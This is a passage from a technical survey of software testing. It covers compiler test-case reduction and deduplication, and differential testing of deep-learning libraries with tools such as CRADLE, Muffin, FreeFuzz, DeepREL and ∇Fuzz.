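| C-Reduce | 192 | 124 |

Only C-Reduce regularly produced programs that the group would put straight into a bug report. In one of them, a developer can see the problem in a few seconds. The program stores 30155 in a union, which is memory that a program can read in more than one way, and prints it first as a 16-bit number and then as a 13-bit one. The second result should be −2613, but when compiled with GCC 4.4.0, the program printed 30155 both times.

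MacIver (2019), who works on a reducer in the Python testing tool Hypothesis, agrees that the best reducers are highly specialized, and says his own reducer shares little with delta debugging beyond its basic greedy search. Specialization requires somebody to write transformations for each language. The online textbook chapter *C-Reduce and Compiler Test-Case Reduction* contrasts C-Reduce with Perses, a reducer that relies on a language's grammar. A grammar can keep variants well formed, but it doesn't provide the rewrites that need knowledge of C.

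### Drifting to another bug

Regehr compares reduction to stories about genies, who grant exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. If the test only checks whether two compilers disagree, the reducer may produce a small program on which they disagree because of a different bug. Chen and colleagues call this *bug slippage*.

Reduction is less likely to switch to a different bug when the compiler crashes, because the compiler usually prints an error message and the test can require the same one. Wrong-code bugs produce no such message. Regehr and colleagues suggest fixing whatever bug the reduced program triggers, then running the original program again to see whether it still fails.

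Chen and colleagues measured how often slippage happens. They needed to know which bug each failing program triggered, so they tested GCC 4.3.0 and SpiderMonkey 1.6 (Firefox's JavaScript engine), old versions whose bugs developers had since fixed. Where they could, they built a version of the compiler with just one bug fixed and ran the failing programs through it. If a program's behaviour changed, it must have triggered that bug. When they could not isolate the fix for a bug, they had to classify the programs by hand.

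Reducing the 2,501 programs that crashed GCC led to a different bug only once. Reducing the 1,298 programs that GCC miscompiled did so 15 times, or about 1% of the time. For SpiderMonkey, the rate was 23%. The researchers suspect this is because SpiderMonkey 1.6 was much buggier, so a shrinking test was more likely to trigger another bug.

Slippage can hide rare bugs, though it doesn't necessarily waste a tester's time, since the reduced program still exposes a real bug. If a program triggers a rare bug before reduction and a common one afterward, it looks like another duplicate and nobody will investigate it.

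### Ranking failures by how different they are

Reduction also makes duplicates easier to spot. Regehr points out in *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* that reduced programs for the same bug often look alike, whereas unreduced ones normally don't. When Chen and colleagues reduced the 2,501 programs that crashed GCC, 1,797 became exact copies of others, leaving 704 distinct programs. But only 23 of the 1,298 miscompiled programs were copies.

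They decided to sort the rest so that programs with different bugs come early in the list. First they needed a *distance*, a number for how different two failures are. They tried many. One was the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of characters that one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into another, applied to the programs or to the compiler's error messages. Another approach counted features of each failure, such as how often each function inside the compiler ran, and computed the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of counts:

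d(v, w) = √( Σᵢ (vᵢ − wᵢ)² )

They gave less weight to features that appear in most failures, since these reveal little.

The ranking method is called *furthest point first*. The next failure on the list is always the one whose nearest neighbour among those already listed is as far away as possible. If L is the list so far, the next item is the x that maximizes

min d(x, y) over all y in L.

For example, if five failures lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 10 and 20 on a line and the list starts at 0, each step adds the failure farthest from its nearest listed failure, giving the order 0, 20, 10, 2, 1. The third is 10 because it is 10 away from the nearest listed failure, while 2 is only 2 away. If only nearby failures share a bug, a developer who reads the first three sees three different bugs.

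This improved on reading in random order, though by very different amounts:

| | Bugs | Speed-up in seeing every bug |
|---|---|---|
| GCC crashes | 11 | 32 times |
| SpiderMonkey | 28 | 4.6 times |
| GCC wrong code | 35 | 2.6 times |

For GCC crashes, the first 15 programs in the ranked list covered all 11 bugs, while random order would take 491 programs. For SpiderMonkey, the first 15 programs showed 11 bugs, compared with five in random order. For GCC's wrong-code bugs, a developer would still have to read 460 programs to see all 35, instead of 1,204. Developers are unlikely to read that many, so the ranking helps by putting more bugs near the top of the list.

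The figures are for the best distance the researchers found in each case, which they could identify only because they already knew which bug caused each failure. For both groups with error messages or other visible symptoms, the best choice combined the text of the program with the text of the output. For wrong-code bugs, the best choice was the list of compiler functions that ran. A tester with a new compiler would have to guess which distance to use. The choice matters little for GCC, where almost every distance beat random order, but on SpiderMonkey seven distances did worse than random.

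Chen and colleagues first tried sorting failures into clusters and reading one from each. This was slower and less effective than furthest point first, and for wrong-code bugs it always missed at least 15 of the 35. They think this is because many bugs appear in only one failing program, while clustering methods are designed to find groups. Furthest point first ranks a lone failure high because it is far from everything else. It can also push known bugs down the list if the tester puts examples of them in L at the start.

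None of this worked well without reduction. On unreduced SpiderMonkey programs, many of the distances did worse than random order, because long programs differ in many ways unrelated to the bug. In *Taming a Fuzzer Using Delta Debugging Trails*, Pei, Christi and colleagues later looked for more information in the series of failing versions that delta debugging produces before the final one.

### Deduplicating by what changed

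Tools like Orion, which change a working program without changing its output, allow a simpler approach. In *Test-Case Reduction and Deduplication Almost for Free with Transformation-Based Compiler Testing*, Donaldson, Thomson and colleagues (2021) record every change the tool makes. If the changed program triggers a bug, they reduce the list of changes and leave the original program alone.

The tool spirv-fuzz tests compilers for SPIR-V, a language that graphics drivers translate into instructions for graphics processors. It makes up to about 2,000 random changes to a program, drawn from 85 types, such as adding a block of code that never runs or moving an instruction. Each type has a condition that must hold for the change to preserve the program's result. When a compiler gives a different result for the changed program, the tool uses delta debugging to look for a short list of changes that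 still causes the difference. If delta debugging removes a change that a later one depends on, the later one's condition fails and the tool skips it.

Every program produced during reduction has the same meaning as the original, so no tool has to check for undefined behaviour. This was useful because SPIR-V had no mature tools for that. In one case the original and reduced programs both had 481 instructions and differed in only one, which carried a hint not to inline a function. From this the developer knew that the bug was related to function calls. Over hundreds of reductions, the final program differed from the original by a median of 8 instructions, compared with 29 for an older tool with a hand-written reducer.

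The remaining changes also help identify duplicates. The method picks the failure that needs the fewest types of change, marks it for a person to investigate, and discards every other failure that shares a type with it. Then it repeats this with the rest. Donaldson and colleagues imagine 100 failures, of which 42 involve only added loads and stores, 35 involve only splitting a block, adding a dead block and replacing a value, and 23 involve at least four of these five types. The method picks one of the 42 and discards the other 41 and all 23 mixed failures. Then it picks one of the 35 and discards the other 34, which leaves two failures to investigate instead of 100.

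The researchers tried the method on 1,467 reduced failures from 78 known crash bugs. It recommended 49 of them, which covered 41 bugs and included eight duplicates. It missed the other 37 bugs, although the paper reports 29. The method cannot list two unrelated bugs if both need a common type of change, so it tends to report too few. This suits a developer who dislikes duplicates, and a tester can run it again after the first bugs are fixed. But the figures cover only crashes, which developers can usually tell apart by their error messages, so they don't show how well the method would sort wrong-code bugs, where testers need more help.

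The results also depend on how the types are defined. If adding a load and adding a store were separate types, a bug that either could trigger might appear twice, so Donaldson and colleagues advise merging types that do similar things.

### A cheap check that gives the same answer every time

All of these reducers run the failing program repeatedly, so the check for the failure must be fast. C-Reduce took a median of 7 minutes on wrong-code bugs with Frama-C as the checker and 72 minutes with KCC. One program took 81 minutes with Frama-C and more than 38 hours with KCC. C-Reduce saves some time by reusing the results of earlier checks.

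The check must also be repeatable. Regehr and colleagues say that every reducer they knew of, including their own, assumes that a given input either always triggers the failure or never does. They turned off a Linux security feature that places programs at random memory addresses, because it made some compiler bugs appear only on some runs. Time and memory limits can have the same effect. Some repeatable bugs are also hard to reduce, such as those that need a large amount of code to exhaust a resource inside the compiler.

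If the randomness cannot be turned off, the tester can repeat each check. Suppose a failure appears with probability p each time. The chance of missing it in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

so a failure that appears half the time needs 7 runs to bring this below 1%, and one that appears a tenth of the time needs 44. A variant counts as failing as soon as one run fails, but the tester can reject it only after all 44 runs succeed. In the eight-line example above, eight of the 12 variants did not fail and four did. At p = 0.1 the same search would take about 390 runs instead of 12.

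Accepting a variant after a single failure carries another risk. Each deletion might make the failure slightly rarer, and this could go undetected until the reduced program fails only once in a thousand runs. A stricter check requires the failure to appear about as often as it did in the original, which takes still more runs. Either way, a single failure is good evidence only if it is unmistakable, such as a crash with a specific message. If the check is that two outputs differ, random variation can pass it.

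### Language models as reducers, and prompts as inputs

A transformation in C-Reduce doesn't have to be correct, because the check rejects any change that loses the bug. A language model can therefore act as another transformation by suggesting shorter programs. It could suggest rewrites that nobody has programmed, such as replacing a complicated loop with the value it computes. However, generating a suggestion takes much longer than deleting a line, and a model that rewrites most of a program at once is more likely to produce one that fails because of a different bug. For wrong-code bugs, the check would not detect the change of bug, and it would still need tools such as Frama-C to rule out undefined behaviour.

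The same algorithm can shorten a prompt, the text that a user gives a language model. The pieces are sentences or words, and the check is whether the model still gives the bad answer. Almost any text is a legitimate prompt, so nothing corresponds to a program that doesn't compile. But shortening a prompt can change which answer is correct. Suppose a prompt asks which of Spain, Italy and Portugal does not border France, and the model wrongly answers "Spain". If the reducer deletes the word "not", the model may still answer "Spain", which is now a correct answer. A check that only looks for "Spain" would accept the shorter prompt. This prompt is like the C program with the missing line, but there is no equivalent of Frama-C to detect it. The tester has to work out the correct answer for each shortened prompt, or allow only deletions that cannot affect it, such as removing irrelevant background.

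Checking the answer is harder still when the fault is a matter of tone or quality. A tester could have a second language model judge each answer, but even a mostly accurate judge may not be good enough. If it wrongly reports the fault in 2% of good answers, and the reducer tries 100 shortened prompts that no longer cause the fault, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The reducer would then keep a prompt that doesn't cause the fault and build every later version on it. Having the judge confirm each reported fault several times helps only if its mistakes are random, not if it consistently misjudges a certain kind of answer.

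## CRADLE: running one neural network on several libraries

Correct libraries round differently, so testers can't require neural network outputs to match exactly, as they can with Csmith's checksums. *CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) adapts differential testing to this problem. It runs the same trained network on several libraries, identifies which differences in output are large enough to matter, and looks for the layer where they began.

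### One model, three backends

Developers often build networks with a high-level library, which provides ready-made layers and leaves the arithmetic to a lower-level library, called the backend. Keras, the most popular high-level library at the time, could run the same model on Google's TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK or Theano. Pham and colleagues counted the code that connects Keras to each library as part of the backend, and several of the bugs they found were in that code.

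The CRADLE study used 30 trained models, including some that classify photographs, steer a car from dashboard images or play Go. It ran each model on labelled data not used in its training, and repeated this with 15 versions of Keras. Because training involves random choices, the study compared only trained models, whose weights no longer change.

The labels do not solve the oracle problem, because a correctly implemented network still makes mistakes. The MobileNetV2 classifier identified a photograph of bananas as a tennis ball when it ran on CNTK or Theano, and as a banana when it ran on TensorFlow. TensorFlow was the faulty backend. Its bug happened to produce the right label for a picture that the network misclassifies when it runs correctly.

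### Measuring the difference

Theano and CNTK always gave slightly different numbers, with gaps from below 10⁻¹⁰ up to 10⁻⁵. No single tolerance would work for all models. LeNet1, a simple image classifier, averages 95% confidence in its first choice, so a drop of 15 percentage points would rarely change its answer. The Go player averages 60%, so the same drop could change its move.

CRADLE therefore measures how well each backend's output matches the label and compares the two results. For a classifier, it scores each output by the rank that the network gives to the correct label:

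σ = 2^(5 − rank) if the rank is 1 to 5, and 0 otherwise.

A correct label ranked first scores 16, second 8, third 4, fourth 2, fifth 1, and anything lower 0. The distance between two backends is the absolute difference between their scores, |σ − σ′|. In one test, the InceptionResNetV2 network ranked "petri dish" first for a photograph of one when it ran on TensorFlow. On CNTK it ranked "analog clock" first, and "petri dish" was not in the top five. The scores are 16 and 0, so the distance is 16, the largest possible.

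Some models output quantities rather than categories. For these, CRADLE computes the average error of each backend's output Y against the recorded values O, and then compares the two errors:

δ = (1/N) Σᵢ |Yᵢ − Oᵢ|

D = |δ − δ′| / (δ + δ′)

Suppose the recorded steering angle is 0, and one backend outputs 0.4 radians while the other outputs −0.1. The errors are 0.4 and 0.1, so D = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

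Pham and colleagues counted two backends as inconsistent on a model if at least one input gave a distance of at least 8 for classifiers or 0.2 for other models. They chose these thresholds to catch as many inconsistencies as possible without false positives on their own models, and cross-validation on subsets of the models gave similar results.

Both distances can miss large differences. If the correct steering angle is 0 and one backend steers 0.4 radians to the left while the other steers 0.4 to the right, their errors are equal and D is 0. Two backends that classify an image as quite different objects also get a distance of 0 if neither has the correct label in its top five. CRADLE deliberately looks for differences that affect how well a model does its job. The second distance can also be too sensitive, because it is a ratio. With a true value of 0, outputs of 0.00002 and 0.00001 give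 D = 0.33, although rounding could explain the gap.

Comparing overall accuracy misses errors that cancel out, although it would be simpler. One bug made a dog-breed model classify individual photographs differently on TensorFlow and CNTK, yet its accuracy was 29.9% on both. At its most sensitive setting, comparing accuracy detected 305 inconsistencies and missed 35 that the ranking distance found.

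### Finding the layer where the difference begins

InceptionResNetV2 calls backend functions 781 times for each image, so knowing that two backends disagree does not tell a developer where to look. CRADLE records every layer's output on both backends and computes δ, the mean absolute difference between them. The layer with the largest δ may not be at fault, because a small early difference can grow as it passes through the network. CRADLE therefore also computes how sharply the difference grows at each layer L:

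R = (δ_L − δ_pre) / (δ_pre + 10⁻⁷)

Here δ_pre is the largest difference among the layers that feed into L, and the small constant prevents division by zero. Pham and colleagues give these values for a photograph of jeans, which the network labelled "jean" on TensorFlow and "mailbag" on CNTK:

| Layer | δ | R |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Batch normalization | 0.0002 | 2,048.6 |
| Activation | below 0.0001 | −0.55 |
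| Convolution | 0.0003 | 2.3 |
| *772 layers omitted* | | |
| Convolution | 0.0138 | 0.55 |
| Batch normalization | 0.3067 | 21.2 |
| Activation | 0.1480 | −0.52 |
| Global average pooling | 0.0860 | −0.42 |
| Final layer | 0.0004 | −1.0 |

The largest δ in the table is near the end, but R is by far the highest at the first batch normalization layer, where the fault entered. The final difference looks tiny because it is an average over 1,000 categories, most of which have a probability near zero on both backends.

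Batch normalization subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The CNTK backend divided by √variance + ε instead. If ε is 0.001 and the variance is 1, the two divisors are about 1.0005 and 1.001, a negligible difference. At a variance of 0.0001 they are about 0.033 and 0.011, so the faulty version's result is about three times as large as it should be. The bug caused inconsistent classifications for 580 of the 5,000 photographs. Keras's developers fixed it after Pham and colleagues reported it.

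CRADLE highlights the quarter of layers with the highest R, nearly 200 layers in a network of this size. The first highlighted layer was the faulty function for four of the seven bugs that caused inconsistencies. For a fifth, the faulty function was among the other highlighted layers, and for the last two, the highlighted layers were only related to the fault. Sorting the results into bugs still took the researchers one to two hours per bug.

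### Crashes, inconsistencies and bugs

Excluding models that a Keras version did not support, 86 of 1,173 runs crashed. Pham and colleagues traced the crashes to five bugs, three in Keras and two in specific backends.

CRADLE found 361 inconsistencies, each a case where two backends disagreed on one model under one version of Keras. Many recurred across Keras versions, so CRADLE merged those with the same distribution of distances over the test data. This left 104, which the researchers traced by hand to seven bugs. Each of the 104 is a real difference, but the number of bugs is a better measure of what CRADLE found.

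Developers had fixed nine of the 12 bugs by the time of publication. Only three of the seven inconsistency bugs were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed two of those. CRADLE's tests covered old versions of Keras, and a later version often already contained a fix. However, Keras's own tests had caught none of the 12.

Two of the bugs concerned *padding*, the blank border that a layer adds so that its output has the same size as its input. When the border needs an odd number of extra columns, one side has to get more than the other, and the mathematics doesn't determine which. The backends padded differently for some combinations of odd and even sizes, which shifted the image slightly. Developers of several models had added workarounds. The inconsistency was a serious problem for anyone who trained a model on one backend and ran it on another, but it was closer to a gap in the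 shared specification than to a wrong formula.

### Mutated and generated models

CRADLE can test only the functions that existing models use, in the ways that they use them. Its successors make new models.

LEMON, by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020), starts from existing models and changes them, for example by adding or deleting layers or altering weights. Its search favours changes that make the libraries' outputs differ more. A bug that causes a difference of 0.00001 looks like rounding, but the bug is easier to recognize if the search can enlarge the difference. *Deep Learning Library Testing via Effective Model Generation* reports that LEMON found 24 new bugs in 20 releases of TensorFlow, Theano, CNTK and MXNet.

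*Audee* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2020) changes layer settings, weights and inputs, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most promising candidates. It looks for crashes and *NaN* ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for a meaningless calculation such as 0/0, as well as differing outputs. The researchers built 260 models from 25 library functions, tested four frameworks, and found 26 previously unknown bugs.

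Mutated models still resemble the originals. LEMON can only insert layers whose output has the same shape as their input, which excludes many functions. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference*, reported that LEMON covers 35 TensorFlow functions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *COMET*, found that earlier techniques covered at most 15.6% of the possible sequences of layers. Their tool aims its mutations at combinations it has not yet tried.

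*Muffin* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) builds its models from scratch. It first generates a random diagram of how layers connect, using one of two templates based on common designs, and then picks a type of layer for each position. It weights each type by 1/(c + 1), where c is the number of times it has used that type. When choosing between a type it has used three times and one it has never used, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so it picks the unused type 80% of the time.

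A randomly generated model has no training, so its answers are meaningless and CRADLE's distances, which depend on labels, don't apply. Muffin instead compares the libraries during training. In each training step, the network computes its output layer by layer, a *loss function* measures the error, and the library works backward through the layers to compute *gradients*, which determine how to adjust each weight. Muffin compares all three stages, using the largest difference between any two corresponding numbers:

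D(X, Y) = max |xₘ − yₘ|

In the forward stage, CRADLE reports a layer if D is above 0.15 for that layer's output but below 0.00001 for every layer that feeds into it. Such a layer received nearly the same input in both libraries but produced clearly different output. The backward stage applies the same rule in reverse.

Muffin found 39 new bugs, 35 of them in Theano and CNTK. Crashes made up 21 of the 39. Of the rest, 12 were in the forward stage, three were in the backward stage, two were in loss functions, and one involved NaN. Muffin used 58 of the 59 functions that Gu and colleagues considered, while LEMON used about 36% of them. Only one of the 19 distinct inconsistencies Muffin found was a false positive, caused by a loss function that multiplies its result by 100 and so magnifies rounding errors.

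One of the reported bugs was in ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. All three libraries computed the function correctly, but Theano passed a gradient back for an input of exactly 0 and the others did not. ReLU has a corner at 0 and no derivative there, so the choice of gradient is a convention, though Gu and colleagues call Theano's choice a bug. They do acknowledge that the specification is unclear when several inputs to a "maximum" layer tie for the largest value. Theano sends the gradient to all of them, while TensorFlow and CNTK choose one.

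### After Keras dropped its other backends

Muffin relied on Keras 2.3.1, the last version of that generation to support several backends. Later releases worked only with TensorFlow, so a tester could no longer run the same Keras model on different libraries. Gu and colleagues therefore tested TensorFlow 2.0.0. They had to check by hand whether the four bugs were still in version 2.6.0, and found that one was gone.

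Keras 3, released in November 2023, restored the choice of library, this time between TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, another Google library. This makes CRADLE's type of comparison possible again for models that use only Keras functions. However, JAX and TensorFlow can both use the same compiler, XLA, so a bug there could affect both in the same way.

Without a common high-level library, testers have to convert models from one framework to another. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* when they re-examined the earlier tools. They generated models in PyTorch and MindSpore, then used separate conversion programs to produce versions for TensorFlow and for ONNX, a format for exchanging models. Conversion can introduce errors of its own, and it sometimes fails. In one of their experiments, none of the altered models could be converted to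 TensorFlow.

### Which bugs mattered to developers

Mu and colleagues reran CRADLE, LEMON and COMET on 23 models, 11 of them from industrial uses such as object detection and medical imaging. They did not rerun Audee, whose code was not public. They also checked what had happened to the bugs reported in the original studies.

| | Bugs in original study | Confirmed or fixed | New inconsistencies | New NaN reports | New crash reports |
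|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRADLE | 12 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LEMON | 24 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Audee | 26 | 16 | not rerun | not rerun | not rerun |
| COMET | 28 | 20 | 0 | 7 | 320 |

None of the reruns found an inconsistency, the type of fault CRADLE was built to detect. Three of LEMON's four reports were false positives. Only six of COMET's 320 crashes were distinct, and developers confirmed three of those. Developers also confirmed all four bug reports that came from COMET's NaN reports. The paper claims 39 new defects overall, but the individual results it describes total fewer than half that.

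Mu and colleagues studied what developers care about by classifying 3,000 reports that the developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore had treated as high priority. About a quarter were crashes, and 13% involved memory or graphics processors. Only about 10% concerned inaccurate or inconsistent results. Thirty-four of the defects that the four tools had found, old and new, matched one of the high-priority types. Developers confirmed 13 as high priority and had fixed five of them.

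Many of the other reports came from unrealistic models. Depending on the type of change, between 16% and 36% of the mutated models were invalid, meaning they crashed or produced numbers outside the usable range because of the mutation rather than a bug. For example, adding layers to one image model 50 times could push its outputs beyond what a 32-bit number can hold. Developers rated other reports "low priority" because the models were too far from real use. Searching for larger differences probably makes this worse, since extreme models tend to produce them.

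Csmith's programs are also unlike anything a person would write, but GCC's developers gave some of the bugs they exposed the highest priority. The C standard specifies what even a strange program must print, so a wrong result is clearly the compiler's fault, whereas no comparable standard specifies how accurately a library must compute a network with absurd weights. CRADLE had avoided this problem by using models that people had already trained and published, but this tested fewer functions.

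Mu and colleagues recommend imitating the changes that developers make to real models, and checking for more than wrong outputs. After they adjusted COMET accordingly, it found seven more defects, all of which developers confirmed. Four involved NaN and one was an inconsistency. The other two were a memory failure in MindSpore on a model that PyTorch ran normally, and an operation that was about 46% slower in MindSpore than in PyTorch. Comparing numerical outputs alone would not have revealed the slow operation, since it can return the right answer.

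## FreeFuzz and its successors: testing library functions one at a time

TensorFlow and PyTorch offer hundreds or thousands of functions, from adding two arrays to computing a whole layer, and the tools that run whole models reach few of them. In *Free Lunch for Testing*, Wei, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that CRADLE's 30 models use 59 TensorFlow functions. LEMON's 12 models use 30 functions, and its mutations add five more. Wei and colleagues listed 1,900 TensorFlow functions to test, and CRADLE's models use about 3% of them. Deng and Wei counted 6,381 in a later release, which would put CRADLE's share below 1%, though many of those functions exist only for compatibility with old versions.

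Testing single functions has other advantages. Rounding errors don't build up over hundreds of layers, and when two results differ, nobody has to work out which layer caused the difference. Testing this way is also faster. On the same old release of TensorFlow, Wei and colleagues' FreeFuzz tested 313 functions in 7 hours, while LEMON took 25 hours to test 35. But this method misses bugs that appear only when functions are combined.

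### FreeFuzz: recorded calls, then variations

Valid arguments for these functions are hard to generate because Python does not require a function to declare its argument types. For instance, the "padding" argument of PyTorch's two-dimensional convolution defaults to 0, which suggests a whole number, but the function also accepts a pair of numbers or the words "valid" or "same".

FreeFuzz gets around this by recording calls that already work. For each library, it runs about 500 code examples from the documentation, more than 1,400 of the library's own tests, and about 100 published models. For every call, it records the type and value of each argument and the shape of each array. This gave Wei and colleagues working calls for 470 PyTorch and 688 TensorFlow functions.

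FreeFuzz then makes 1,000 variations for each function. It may change an argument's type, such as replacing 32-bit numbers with 16-bit ones, or pick a random value. It may also borrow a value recorded for an argument with the same name in another function, preferring functions with similar definitions. The similarity of two definitions A and B is

Sim(A, B) = 1 − Levenshtein(A, B) / (length of the longer one)

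and the probability of borrowing from A is proportional to exp(Sim). As Sim lies between 0 and 1, the most similar function is at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the least similar, so the preference is mild. In one case, FreeFuzz took the padding style "reflect" from the two-dimensional convolution and gave it to the three-dimensional one, which crashed even though its documentation lists "reflect" as valid.

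FreeFuzz runs each call once on the CPU and twice on the GPU. One GPU run uses CuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast neural network routines, and the other has CuDNN turned off.

One of the bugs it found was in the two-dimensional convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over an image. In the failing test, the image had 64 channels, each with 32 × 32 random numbers. The grid was a single cell that moved two cells at a time, so it stopped at 16 × 16 positions. Counting rows r and columns c from 0, output channel j is

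outⱼ(r, c) = biasⱼ + Σₖ weightⱼₖ · inputₖ(2r, 2c)

where k runs over the 64 input channels. Each output is therefore a sum of only 65 terms, and correct implementations should differ only in the last digits. There were 128 output channels, or 32,768 numbers in all. They added up to −523.53 with CuDNN and −601.62 without it, a gap of 15%.

The test used PyTorch's function for comparing arrays, which by default accepts two numbers a and b if

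|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ · |b|

This requires agreement to about five digits, so the test failed. The two GPU results alone could not show which was wrong, but the CPU result showed that the fault occurred only on the GPU with CuDNN off. PyTorch's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

Some of FreeFuzz's variations are invalid calls, so it ignores any that fail with an ordinary error message on every backend. But an invalid call can still reveal a bug if the backends handle it differently. When FreeFuzz passed random positions to a PyTorch function that reverses pooling, the CPU version stopped with an error but the GPU version silently returned a wrong result. PyTorch's developers gave high priority to adding the missing check, whereas C compilers are not required to detect undefined behaviour.

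Wei and colleagues reported 49 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Developers confirmed 38 of them as new and had fixed 21 by the time of publication. CRADLE and LEMON could have found only one of the 49. However, some of FreeFuzz's tests failed on one machine and passed on another with the same script and library version, probably because the hardware differed. Developers may therefore be unable to reproduce some failures.

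### DeepREL: functions that should be equivalent

Deng and Wei point out that a library's CPU and GPU versions often share code or design, so comparing them can miss bugs that affect both. Their tool, DeepREL, instead compares functions in the same library that should behave alike.

DeepREL looks for pairs of functions with similar names and arguments or similar one-sentence descriptions in the documentation. For each function, it takes the ten most similar and matches their arguments to the function's own by name, type and position. For example, PyTorch has one function that splits an array vertically and another that splits it along any chosen dimension. DeepREL matches their first two arguments and leaves the second function's third argument, the dimension, at its default of 0, which means a vertical split.

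DeepREL then runs both functions on up to 100 recorded inputs. If they return the same result on every one, it treats them as *value-equivalent*, which is equivalence modulo inputs applied to library functions. If the values differ, it checks for a weaker relation, *status equivalence*, which requires only that both functions succeed, both report an ordinary error or both crash. For example, PyTorch has two functions that reduce an array to a requested output size, one by averaging regions and the other by taking their maximums. They return different numbers but should accept the same output sizes. When DeepREL requested an output with a dimension of −36, the maximum function reported an error and the averaging function did not. Checking status also avoids having to choose a numerical tolerance.

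DeepREL found 13,098 pairs, about half of them value-equivalent. Whenever it calls a new function successfully, it can use that function to find more pairs, and in this way it reached 2,973 functions, up from FreeFuzz's 1,158. Many pairs exist because a library offers the same operation under two names, so the functions may run the same code and share its errors. In a sample of 2,692 equivalent pairs mentioned in the documentation, 1,828 existed for compatibility between TensorFlow versions.

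Comparing even closely related functions can reveal a bug. Deng and Wei used two forms of the same PyTorch function to find the sixth-smallest number in a list of five. The two forms returned different answers because the function read memory outside the list, and its result could change from run to run. Running either form twice might therefore also have exposed the bug.

DeepREL found 162 bugs, of which developers confirmed 106 as new and rejected seven. In one rejected case, a PyTorch function that returns both the standard deviation and the mean gave a different mean from the function that returns only the mean. The developers said the two were not meant to give the same result. PyTorch's developers marked 23 of DeepREL's reports as high priority, 13.5% of all the high-priority reports they received in those three months.

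FreeFuzz could have found only nine of the 106 confirmed bugs. This is partly because it tests fewer functions, but 44 of the bugs involved only functions it covers. It would have missed at least 35 of those, which supports the argument that comparing backends is not enough.

The drawback is more false positives. Of the 1,725 pairs that disagreed during testing, 530 (31%) did so for reasons other than a bug. The false positive rate was 15% for value-equivalent pairs and 37% for status-equivalent ones. Most false positives came from pairs that DeepREL had wrongly accepted because the recorded inputs did not include a case where they legitimately differ.

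### Comparing different ways to compute a gradient

Training depends on gradients as well as outputs, but CRADLE and FreeFuzz don't test gradients. Muffin compares them between libraries, though only for a few functions. *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) presents ∇Fuzz, a tool that checks a function's gradients without a second function or library. A library can usually compute the same gradient in several ways, and ∇Fuzz compares the results.

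Suppose we want to know how fast f = log(x₁x₂) + sin(x₁) changes with x₁ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.

- *Forward mode* follows the change from the input to the output. The product x₁x₂ changes at rate 2, so its logarithm changes at rate 2/2 = 1. The sine changes at rate cos(1) = 0.54, so f changes at rate 1.54.
- *Reverse mode* works backward from the output. The logarithm changes at rate 1/2 with the product, and the product changes at rate 2 with x₁, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. Adding 0.54 for the sine again gives 1.54.
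- *Numerical differentiation* runs the function on either side of the point and computes (f(x₁ + ε) − f(x₁ − ε)) / 2ε. With ε = 0.01, this is (1.5499 − 1.5191) / 0.02 = 1.54.

Libraries mostly use reverse mode for training because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every weight, while forward mode needs a separate pass for each input.

∇Fuzz uses FreeFuzz's method to generate inputs. It first runs a library function ten times on each input and drops the function if the outputs vary, so that randomness is not mistaken for a bug. Next, it checks that the function's output stays the same when the library is also computing gradients. In one case, a function in JAX, Google's numerical library, returned 1 on its own and 4 when JAX was also computing gradients in reverse mode, for the same out-of-range position in a list. Finally, ∇Fuzz compares the gradients, and if they agree, it can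 repeat the whole test on the gradient function itself.

Comparing forward and reverse mode reveals errors that affect only one of them. For example, PyTorch's trace function adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and a matrix with four rows and two columns has two diagonal entries. Forward mode correctly gave a gradient of 1 for those two entries and 0 elsewhere, but reverse mode gave 1 for three entries.

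However, both modes can use the same wrong formula. PyTorch's hardshrink function returns x if |x| is greater than a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0 it always returns x, so its gradient is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, both modes computed a gradient of 0, and only numerical differentiation gave the right answer. Of the 107 confirmed bugs in the libraries' differentiation code, 47 affected both modes.

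Numerical differentiation causes many false alarms, though. Like ReLU, the absolute value function has no gradient at 0, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. JAX returns 1 there and the numerical method gives 0, but neither is wrong. ∇Fuzz therefore checks five random points within 0.0001 of the input and ignores the disagreement if the numerical gradient or the output differs at any of them. With a distance of 0.001, it would have missed two real bugs in PyTorch.

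∇Fuzz also skips functions whose input and output have different precision. If a function converts 16.0 to a 16-bit number, adding 0.0001 to the input doesn't change the rounded output, so the numerical gradient is 0 when it should be 1. Together, these two filters reduced the share of false positives among gradient disagreements from 67% to 22%. The overall false positive rate was 19%.

Yang, Tu and colleagues found 173 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow. Developers confirmed 144, including 117 that were new, and rejected six. One rejected report concerned a JAX function given an input in a very low-precision number format. Its gradient was 0.344 in reverse mode and 0.375 in forward mode, while the exact value is about 0.405. JAX's developers replied that this inaccuracy was reasonable in deep learning in exchange for speed.

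### Matching functions across frameworks

Different frameworks have more independent code, but a tester must find out which of their functions correspond. Deng, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs*, present TensorScope, a tool that finds these matches in converters, the programs that translate a model from one framework to another. A converter contains rules for replacing each function with its counterpart and matching up their arguments. TensorScope used these rules to test 1,658 functions in six frameworks.

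TensorScope also uses each function's documentation and source code to work out which arguments it accepts. Values that both counterparts accept make good ordinary tests. Where the two accept different ranges, bugs are likely at the edges of those ranges.

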